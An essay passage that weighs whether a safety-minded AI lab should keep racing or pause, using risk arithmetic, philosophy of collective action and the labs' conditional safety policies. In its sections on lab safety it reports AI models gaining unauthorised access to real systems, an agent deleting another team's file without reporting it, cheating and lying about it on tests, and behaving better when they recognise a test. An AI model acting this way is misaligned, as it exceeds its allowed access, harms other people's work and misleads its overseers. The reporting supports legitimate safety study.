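Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, published in the autumn of 2026, gives a different argument for continuing. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, which is to work for a global pause in AI development, and Plan C, which is everything else and serves as the fallback if no pause happens.

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander defends the enforcement system for one form of Plan A, a deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either country stop them from running, so neither would have to trust the other.

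As Buterin describes Plan C, labs that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over labs that do not. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful labs agree on a pause among themselves and turn their full attention to making one AI safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the careless labs catch up. Going fast early therefore gives the careful labs time for alignment work that a lab with a rival close behind would not have.

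Alexander prefers Plan A but expects it to fail. He thinks Plan C succeeds in many of the futures that go well, so people should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C. Plan A requires public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying a deal, while Plan C requires companies full of people who take alignment seriously. If those people all stop unilaterally, only the careless labs will be left when Plan A fails.

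Mowshowitz thinks the need for a fallback is Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that it makes every resignation or halt a mistake, and he expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help even Plan C on balance. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objects that Alexander's conclusions do not hold for a lab that halts for a limited time and moves its staff to alignment and product work.

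The two sides also disagree about Plan C's chances. Alexander puts the overall probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%. He thinks a really good version of Plan C has a better than 90% chance of working, but says that version would be a much better world than he expects to see. Success would mean patching together ordinary alignment methods until AI systems can take over alignment research. Mowshowitz agrees that this might work but doubts that the labs would carry it out competently. He also fears that people would use even well-aligned AI in ways that end in disaster.

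### When continuing lowers the total risk

An example with invented numbers shows how safe the careful lab has to be. If it stops, its rivals build powerful AI with a 25% risk of catastrophe. If it continues, it gets there first half the time, and its own system then carries a risk of r. The other half of the time a rival gets there first, and because the competition has made the rival hurry, the rival's system carries a risk of 30%. The total risk if the careful lab continues is

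0.5 × r + 0.5 × 30% = 0.5r + 15%.

The total is below 25% only if r is below 20%. At r = 10%, continuing lowers the total from 25% to 20%. At r = 22%, the lab is safer than its rivals would be without it, but continuing raises the total to 26% because the lab's small advantage does not make up for the pressure it puts on them.

Let p be the chance that the careful lab is first if it continues, and r the risk from its system if it is. Let q be the risk from a rival's system if the careful lab continues but a rival is first, and s the risk from a rival's system if the careful lab stops. Continuing is better when pr + (1 − p)q < s, or equivalently when r < (s − (1 − p)q) / p.

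| Change to the example | p | q | s | Continue only if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| The lab is usually first | 80% | 30% | 25% | about 24% |
| The lab is seldom first | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Competition makes rivals much more reckless | 50% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Rivals copy the lab's safeguards | 50% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Rivals are more cautious once the lab has left | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

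If the lab's chance of being first is below one in six, continuing is worse than stopping even if its own system would be perfectly safe, because the harm from hurrying its rivals outweighs the little it can contribute.

Amodei claims that leadership has two effects: a race to the top, which lowers q, and an acceleration of the field, which raises it. His argument depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either. If the race to the top has the larger effect and q falls to 20%, the lab may continue even with a system slightly more dangerous than the ones its rivals would have built alone.

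The example also assumes that the danger ends once the careful lab has built a safe system. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that catastrophe could strike long after someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Suppose that r is 10%, but that a rival still builds a system with a 20% risk after the careful lab succeeds. When the careful lab is first, the chance that at least one of the two systems causes a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The total risk becomes 14% + 15% = 29%, which is higher than if the lab had stopped.

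### Whether the careful lab is safer

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the careful lab. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to July and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could conceal, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

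Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly light and relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but did neither.

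These findings weaken the case for continuing. In the example, r is the risk from the far more capable system that the lab is racing to build, and limited capability will not protect anyone from that system. Doubts about detection can also raise the lab's estimate of r. Suppose a lab is 80% sure that its system carries a risk of 5%, but sees a 20% chance that its tests have missed something and the true risk is 90%. Its average estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%. Under the original numbers it should stop, even though it believes the risk is probably only 5%.

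METR also questioned how Anthropic had judged its progress in automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A lab that intends to stop in time has to notice when it reaches such a threshold.

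Anthropic's record with accidents is mixed. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A later, broader scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The company searched hard and published what it found, but for months it had failed to notice that its models were breaking into real systems.

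None of this compares Anthropic with its rivals, as the argument requires. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which does compare labs. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent games a task instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they cheated.

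OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. If either company halted development and the work shifted to xAI, the resulting models might well be less safe, as the argument for continuing predicts.

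The rates are not enough to identify one careful lab, however. Anthropic's newest models cheated about five times as often as the best model from OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face in July. Yet in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's cultural problems deeper than Anthropic's. Cheating rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8%, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of company.

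Cheating on ordinary tasks is also only an indirect sign of how a much stronger system would behave, though Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays Gray Swan's view that it reveals something about higher stakes. A good score is less informative than a bad one because a model may behave well when it recognises a test, which Anthropic lists as a possible limitation of its report. A low cheating rate on one test also does not guarantee a low rate on others. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

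### Whether there is a lead to spend

Plan C fails if the careful labs have no lead when they need one. When Alexander defended his 90% figure, Oliver Habryka replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Amodei's estimate of the time needed gives Habryka some support. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he hopes to get that time through coordination, whereas a lab that halts alone gains at most the length of its lead.

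Outsiders cannot tell how far ahead any lab is, because labs run models internally before releasing them, but the public evidence suggests close competition. Gray Swan dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November, and Mowshowitz thinks recent models from Google and Meta may have made those companies more competitive. A lab with a one-month lead would use it up with a halt only about twice as long as OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer.

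Leads also get shorter as progress speeds up. A capability gap that would take a rival six months to close at today's pace will take three if the rival works twice as fast. Anthropic's own pace has roughly doubled in a year. If its rivals speed up in the same way, Anthropic will need a larger capability gap to keep the same lead in months.

Choosing the last possible moment is also difficult, because the careful lab would have to know how close its rivals were, and they would have the same reasons as Anthropic to hide their progress. A lab that overestimates its lead loses the race during its own pause, and one that underestimates it releases a system it could have worked on for longer. A nervous lab will prefer to release early, which gives up some of the alignment work that was supposed to justify the race.

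Plan C also merely postpones unilateral restraint. Unless every serious competitor joins, the careful labs will still have to halt while others continue, and by then the commercial rewards and the fear of losing will both be greater than they are now. Anthropic delayed part of its training in the summer of 2026, so a lab can give up some time under pressure. But if a lab won't give up a few weeks today, there is little reason to believe it will give up its whole lead later.

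### Each side's belief that it is the careful one

Any lab that considers itself careful can make the argument for continuing. According to an older post on Astral Codex Ten, people who worried about AI safety started the best AI companies, and did so for safety reasons. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, for example, was a very early advocate of AI safety. Each founder may have been right that the existing labs were too careless, but together they created several competing labs where there might have been fewer.

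Mowshowitz reports that many people at Anthropic expect to muddle through because they think they are better at running things than their rivals. Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and an openly nationalist plan for American dominance, since both rest on their supporters' belief that they are the good side. That belief is sometimes true, and Gray Swan's figures show that labs do differ. But a lab should rely on outside measurements like these before its own opinion, and at least two rival companies could use the measurements so far to claim to be the careful one.

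Supporters of continuing often answer that some rivals are plainly worse. Amodei's first reason against stopping AI development is that authoritarian states must not build it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that he and Sam Altman have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. These supporters fear that AGI would give its owner enough military and economic power to dominate everyone else, and that an authoritarian state would use that power to abolish free elections and entrench its rule for good. Such a loss might be as lasting as the other catastrophes, so someone who takes it seriously should count it in the rivals' risk. In the example, if the possibility of permanent tyranny raises the risk from stopping to 30% and the other numbers stay the same, the careful lab may continue with any r below 30%.

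The argument that a halt would help authoritarian states is weaker than it looks when applied to a single lab. If Anthropic halted tomorrow, its customers and much of its staff would probably go to OpenAI or Google, which are also American. The halt would help an authoritarian state only to the extent that the American lead depends on Anthropic in particular. The argument is much stronger against a halt by the whole country, which Amodei also opposes.

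Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the reply for countries as well. They accept for the sake of argument that the winner could dominate the losers, but still conclude that a state harms its own interests by racing, because a race makes a misaligned AI more likely to take control. A race also gives a state that is falling behind a motive to attack before its opponent finishes, and care inside a lab does not remove that motive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible because a country can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation or deterrence. Amodei mentions one small sign of such influence: the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

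### The dispute over one-sided nuclear disarmament

Alexander compares a lab that stops unilaterally to a country that gives up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as wanting a treaty under which everyone disarms, but not thinking any country should disarm alone. Philosophers argued over unilateral nuclear disarmament in the early 1980s, also by comparing expected losses.

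In *Missiles and Morals*, Douglas Lackey (1982) made a utilitarian case for the United States to give up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Disarming might make a Soviet attack more likely, but an attack on a country that could not strike back would kill far fewer people than an all-out war between nuclear powers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the weapons brings a 2% chance of a war that kills 300 million people, and disarming brings a 5% chance of an attack that kills 50 million. Disarming is then better, because the expected deaths are 2.5 million, compared with 6 million from keeping the weapons.

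Gregory Kavka's reply, *Doubts About Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament* (1983), questioned whether the risks of disarming were as small as Lackey's case required, since an undefended country invites coercion as well as attack. With the numbers above, disarming stops being better once the chance of an attack on the disarmed country passes 12%, and nobody could reliably tell 5% from 12%. The careful lab has the same problem with r, because a difference of a few percentage points decides whether it should continue, and forecasts of AI risk differ by far more than that.

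Pace thinks Alexander's comparison overlooks how AI differs from nuclear weapons. In one of Pace's own analogies, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device, arguing that its people are more upstanding than those at a rival already building one. A country can keep missiles for decades as a deterrent without firing them, but a lab that builds an unsafe superintelligence may cause the catastrophe without any enemy's involvement, and it deters nobody by building it. The case for keeping a dangerous technology is therefore weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, unless the careful lab's system really is much safer than its rivals'.

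Russell Hardin's reply to Lackey, *Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament* (1983), considered mutual disarmament. Someone who cares about consequences has much better reason to want both sides to disarm than just one, and has to ask which policy makes that more likely. A lab that decides to keep going faces the same question. Continuing might give it a say in the terms of a coordinated pause, as Amodei hopes, or it might convince its rivals that nobody will ever stop.

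## The view that restraint is owed only if rivals share it

Many people think a lab should hold back if its rivals do, but has no duty to do so alone. This view contains a reciprocity condition, which makes one actor's restraint depend on similar restraint by others. The view still demands more than self-interest does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish lab would continue even after its rival had stopped, while a lab that accepts the condition has to stop too and give up the extra gain. It may continue only if its rival does.

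### Hobbes on keeping rules that others break

The classic defence of this condition comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argues that even where no government protects people from one another, they can work out by reason certain rules, which he calls laws of nature, such as to seek peace and to keep agreements. In chapter 15 he writes that these laws always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so everyone must want them to take effect, but that they bind in outward action (*in foro externo*) only where a person has enough security that others will keep them too. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would become prey to others and bring about his own "certain ruin". Hobbes adds that a person who has that security and still breaks the laws is seeking war.

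Hobbes's second law of nature, in Part I of *Leviathan*, contains the same condition. A man should be willing to give up some of his freedom for the sake of peace "when others are so too". If they are not, he would only make himself their prey, "which no man is bound to" do.

By security, Hobbes means what game theorists call assurance, which is confidence that others will follow the rule too. Without it, people no longer have a duty to act on the rule, but they must still want it to hold and seek peace. A lab that followed Hobbes could keep developing AI while its rivals did, but it would also have to work for conditions in which they could all stop. If it lobbied against common rules, it could not use their absence as an excuse to continue.

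Hobbes excused people from restraint when it would put their lives in danger. A company that loses customers, or even goes bankrupt, is not in that position, and Anthropic has enough cash to survive a halt of some weeks. His excuse therefore applies better to a company refusing an indefinite halt than to one refusing a short halt. It applies better still to a state that fears conquest by a rival with superintelligence.

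### Johnson's herders

In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, Johnson (2003) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the fear of ruin. He considers herders who share a pasture of 100 animals. A herder who adds another gains the animal's full value and bears about a hundredth of that value in damage to the grazing. If she removes one, she loses its full value and gets back about a hundredth in better grazing, and her neighbours' animals can eat the grass she saved. Together the herders ruin the pasture, though no single herd is large enough to ruin it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons.

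Johnson argues that a herder on a shared pasture has no duty to cut her herd alone to a size that would be sustainable if everyone did the same, though many people believe she does. The only reason to cut is to save the pasture, and she cannot reasonably expect to save it alone. In his words, "no one has an obligation to beggar herself without purpose". Her duty is to work for an agreement that limits everyone's herd, and to keep it once it exists, even if she loses something by it and suspects that a few others are cheating. Organising is also more promising than lone restraint because nobody can take the benefits of her efforts, whereas a neighbour's sheep can eat the grass she leaves.

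The *Pacing the Frontier* petition is close to what Johnson recommends, since the signatories asked for tools to slow the whole field and did not stop work themselves. But Johnson calls the duty to organise an imperfect one, Kant's term for a duty that does not specify how much time and effort a person must give. It is therefore hard to say when a lab has done enough, and signing a petition requires very little of a chief scientist.

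The philosopher Marion Hourdequin answered Johnson in 2010, arguing that individuals should cut their own greenhouse gas emissions as well as campaign for collective measures. She appealed partly to integrity, the fit between what people call for in public and how they live. In a second reply, *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), she argued that unilateral reductions communicate something to other people and can make a collective action problem easier to solve by changing its structure. By then she and Johnson agreed that individuals have some obligation to reduce their emissions, but they still disagreed about how much personal cuts spur wider change.

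Hourdequin's argument is stronger for labs than for drivers. Hardly anyone notices when one driver gives up a car, but every rival would notice if Google DeepMind stopped training. Johnson says lone restraint fails because it limits what people can tell each other, a problem he expects to be worst when there are very many users, but there are only a few frontier labs. Their small number also makes an agreement easier to reach, so it supports Johnson's preferred remedy as well as Hourdequin's.

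In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn agrees with Johnson that the herders have a duty to organise, but gives them a stronger reason for it. Johnson derives it from a general duty to promote the common good, which passers-by also have. Kahn points out that the herders are helping to cause the damage, so they have to take reasonable precautions against harming others, just as people who put on a fireworks display do. Working for an agreement is one such precaution. She can therefore ask more of the herders than of bystanders.

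Kahn does not require the herders to remove their animals, because they need the animals to feed and clothe their families. But she thinks people probably must stop contributing to a serious harm if they would not lose too much by stopping, each contribution makes the harm worse, and no moral reason favours contributing. A lab's staff would not starve if the lab halted development. Its leaders would have to argue that the loss was still excessive, or that the cures and defences they hoped to build gave them a moral reason to continue.

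### When competition excuses a firm

Business ethicists have asked when a manager may do something undesirable because competitors do it. Green (1991), in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?*, proposes five conditions, which concern the following points:

- Refusing to join in would unavoidably harm the firm or the people it is responsible for. Going out of business would count.
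- The practice does not inflict too much direct harm on others. This limit rules out violence, for example, unless lives are at stake.
- Joining in would not encourage others to behave in the same way.
- Refusing would not discourage them from doing so.
- Refusing would unavoidably cause serious harm to other people.

A frontier lab would have trouble with most of these. Losing some revenue is not the same as going out of business, and a catastrophe would be a very large direct harm. Rivals also watch the leading labs closely, so scaling up probably encourages them, and halting might make them hesitate.

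The last condition resembles the careful lab's argument that everyone would be in more danger without it. Green connects it to the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose leaders often argued that cooperating with the Germans prevented worse suffering. He accepts the logic of their argument but notes that they usually turned out to be tragically wrong about the facts. People under that kind of pressure are badly placed to judge what will happen if they refuse. Executives whose company depends on the answer have the same problem in a much milder form.

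Richard De George was sceptical of the excuse that everybody's doing it. His reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), observes that children try it on their parents without success. Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it held ten just men, and did not argue that its people were just because they all behaved alike. Green's conditions partly meet this objection, because they give little weight to how common a practice is and much to the harm that joining in or refusing would do.

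In 1992, Manuel Velasquez used Hobbes to argue that a multinational company with international competitors has no moral obligation to contribute to global goods such as the ozone layer if no international agency can make those competitors contribute too. He limited the argument to companies that do not deal with each other repeatedly and cannot effectively signal that they are reliable. Velasquez found this conclusion deplorable and called for an agency with the power to enforce contributions.

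Frontier labs do not fit Velasquez's conditions well. The same few companies compete repeatedly, and each can build a reputation. They can also let outsiders inspect their work, as Amodei promised Anthropic would. Velasquez's exemption applies only where effective signals are impossible, so labs do not qualify merely because an inspector might miss something.

Gulick's *International Business and the Common Good* calls Velasquez's paper clear and persuasive, but emphasises that multinationals have increasingly escaped government control by playing governments off against one another. This makes the lack of enforcement a weaker excuse, since a company that helps to keep regulators weak is partly responsible for it. The same would be true of an AI lab that threatened to move abroad whenever a government proposed limits.

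### A factory that poisons a river

Johnson and Velasquez write mostly about people who fail to help protect something everyone shares. A lab may be putting strangers' lives at risk, which is worse, and people do not normally need assurance from others before they stop doing that.

Suppose that five factories dump poison in a river because treating it would make their goods too expensive to sell. Each factory's waste kills ten people a year. If one owner stops, ten fewer people die each year even if the other four carry on as before, so their refusal to stop is a poor excuse for him to continue. Some of his customers will move to the other factories, which may then dump more, but his decision still saves lives unless they replace all the poison he stopped dumping. If they replace 80% of it, he saves two people a year.

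In another version of the case, the river can safely dilute the waste of two factories, but any more kills fifty people a year. If one owner stops, four factories still dump and fifty people still die. This is much closer to Johnson's pasture, and it is reasonable to say that each owner's main duty is to get the others to agree on treatment.

Johnson accepts the distinction. He writes that a murderer has to stop regardless of what other murderers do, because each murder has its own victim. He also says his argument is not meant for cases where one user can do the damage alone. In the worked example, the risk of catastrophe is still 15% when only one lab continues developing AI, so a single lab is dangerous enough to fall outside his argument.

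He also discusses people who each throw a pebble onto a pile that eventually crushes an innocent person. No single pebble does harm, but he thinks throwing one is wrong because society already has a shared rule against helping to kill innocent people. He would partly excuse someone whom a dictator had threatened with prison or death, but not someone greedy for a reward, and AI executives look more like the person who wants the reward.

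A defender of the labs can reply that AI development is more like grazing, because it was harmless for decades and society has not yet agreed when it becomes too dangerous. This is a fair point about the pace of the field. If the danger is that all the labs together are moving faster than laws and defences can adapt, one lab's slowdown may achieve little, and it is reasonable for a lab to hold back only if its rivals do. That condition is much less reasonable when a developer thinks its own system could escape and kill people, because the rule against gambling with strangers' lives already applies without any new agreement.

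### Reciprocity conditions in the labs' policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

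Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. Rodriguez (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes it as a rule that OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does. Her paraphrase includes the competitive motive but leaves out all four conditions.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents. If a rival already sells an unguarded model that can help to make a weapon, criminals will use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards on an equally capable model will stop few of them. But a second badly controlled model adds its own risk of accidents. The clause can therefore justify looser controls on users more easily than looser control of the model itself.

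Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model approached the threshold for critical cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 framework and concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, which required stronger safeguards.

Anthropic was more open about changing its policy because of competition. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

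The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from 8 July argues that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

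GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Protection at RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for preventing model theft, became a recommendation for the industry. But GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard and added regular risk reports and a public list of non-binding safety goals. Even so, GovAI's initial reaction to the change was rather negative.

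Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Hobbes would have found this a poor reason to withdraw a promise. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he says that fear of the other side cancels an agreement only if it comes from something that happened after the agreement, because a danger that did not stop someone from making a promise should not excuse him from keeping it. Anthropic already had competitors when it published its first policy in 2023. However, it made its promise to the public, not as part of a bargain with those competitors, and it changed the policy openly instead of waiting to break it in a crisis.

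An appendix to the July policy lists Anthropic's remaining commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress. The last row below describes the main situation the list leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
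| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

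The appendix leaves out the case that matters most in a close race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations the appendix does not cover, and an April revision made this clearer, but that does not commit it to pausing.

The standard of evidence also favours continuing. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors and is 80% sure that each has strong safeguards. If those judgements are independent, it can be only about 41% sure that all four do, which is not strong evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Unless rivals let outsiders check their work, the commitment to match them may never take effect.

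Google DeepMind had written a similar condition into its Frontier Safety Framework by February 2025, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. This is broader than OpenAI's clause because it can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

### Whether such clauses lower standards

If several labs adopted a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful developer could set the minimum for all of them. Suppose three labs' safeguards score 80, 80 and 40 on some scale. Either careful lab could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the third. If the third then fell to 30, the careful labs could drop to 31. OpenAI's promise not to increase overall risk should prevent most of this decline if the company applies it honestly. But none of the clause's four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its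 safeguards when the careless rival improves.

Anthropic's commitments to match competitors' better safeguards can raise standards. If a competitor finds a way to improve its safeguards that Anthropic could also manage, Anthropic has to make a significant effort to catch up. This works best for easy improvements, since Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model to make them.

Withdrawing a promise may also weaken other labs' promises. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. They saw little reason for other labs to make commitments if Anthropic could not commit itself.

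So far the decline is clearer in what labs promise than in what they do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the pause commitment. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in the summer despite having a clause that could excuse it from acting alone. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. But these steps were small compared with an open-ended halt, which Anthropic's old promise might eventually have required.

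### Who decides that a rival has defected

In Hobbes's state of nature, each person judges whether their own fears are justified, which is one reason he thinks people need a government. The labs are in much the same position. Anthropic's appendix relies on the company's best judgement when evidence about rivals is incomplete. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decides how to interpret the policy. The annual outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it made the right decision. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, which would at least let outsiders challenge its reasoning.

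A lab that wants to continue has an obvious motive to conclude that a rival's safeguards are not comparable to its own. Honest mistakes can also end mutual restraint. Suppose two labs check on each other every quarter, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that the other has defected. If a lab resumes work whenever it finds this, the chance that both are still holding back after a year is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. If there are five labs and each checks the other four, there are 20 checks every quarter, and the chance that all five are still holding back after three months is about 36%.

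Labs could reduce false alarms about defection by requiring stronger evidence before they resume development, but this would give a real defector more time. An independent inspector would be better placed to detect defection without raising false alarms. Anthropic says its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Inspectors would still need agreed standards, particularly where labs differ in capability and a similar-looking halt would burden one much more than another.

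### Promises to stop if everyone else does

In March 2026, the campaign group StopTheRace planned a protest outside major AI companies' offices. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), the group demanded that each company commit to stopping AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. The organisers left out Google DeepMind because its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already informally agreed to something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy stopped short of an explicit commitment. Scott Alexander considered the demand reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness.

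Most campaigners for a pause accept some version of the condition that rivals must pause too. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who keep accusing these campaigners of wanting to stop alone. It quotes the group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China would also have to sign. It also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

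The wording of such a promise can determine whether anyone has to stop. Suppose three labs each promise to stop once the other two have stopped. All three can keep this promise forever without stopping, because each is waiting for the others. If each instead promises to stop once the other two have made the same promise, all three must stop once the last one has promised. StopTheRace's March demand takes this second form, since it depends on other companies' agreement and not on their having already stopped. Many treaties similarly take effect only after enough states have ratified them.

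Requiring every company in the world to sign gives even small companies far from the frontier a veto. A promise covering only the major labs would be easier to bring into force, but an outsider could use the pause to catch up. The signatories might accept that risk for a few months if the outsider were far enough behind.

A lab that makes a conditional promise gives up almost nothing until the condition is met, so Hassabis's informal agreement is weak evidence that he would stop. Semafor reports that he and Amodei suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulatory input. A formal public promise would still be useful in a stag hunt, because if breaking it would be embarrassing, rivals might trust it enough to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise would need inspection and penalties to enforce it.

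Johnson rejects a duty of lone restraint, but he writes that the duty to seek an agreement may involve unilateral action, "since someone must be the initiator". He adds that cutting one's own use first may be necessary to convince others that one is sincere.

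## The view that one lab should stop first, for a limited time

A lab could stop first for a few months rather than indefinitely. It would give up less, and it would learn whether its rivals are willing to follow. Irving argued for such a pause in his November 2026 reply to Alexander.

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and was then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects basic disagreements about AI safety that he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course, so he thinks people have to pause now, before those disagreements are settled.

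### Irving's proposal

The plan has five parts:

1. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments meant to make models more capable.
2. It defines the halt itself, in terms of its own teams and projects.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.
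4. It offers to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen the definition, so that the halt gradually becomes compatible with what they do.
5. If the halt does not lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

Labs entering a coordinated pause have to agree on what counts as capability research, even though they organise their work differently. A pause is more practical for a lab acting alone, because it can name the teams that will stop. OpenAI took a smaller step of this kind in August, when it called a halt and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). But a lab that sets its own definition can spare the work it least wants to give up.

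The fifth part provides the fallback that Alexander found missing from SURA. Irving's lab resumes work with a smaller lead and still has most of the people needed for Plan C.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, favours a similar sequence for the United States. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate hard for an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. A unilateral pause cannot last that long,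 so its main value is that it might lead to a deal.

### The June proposal for a three-month halt

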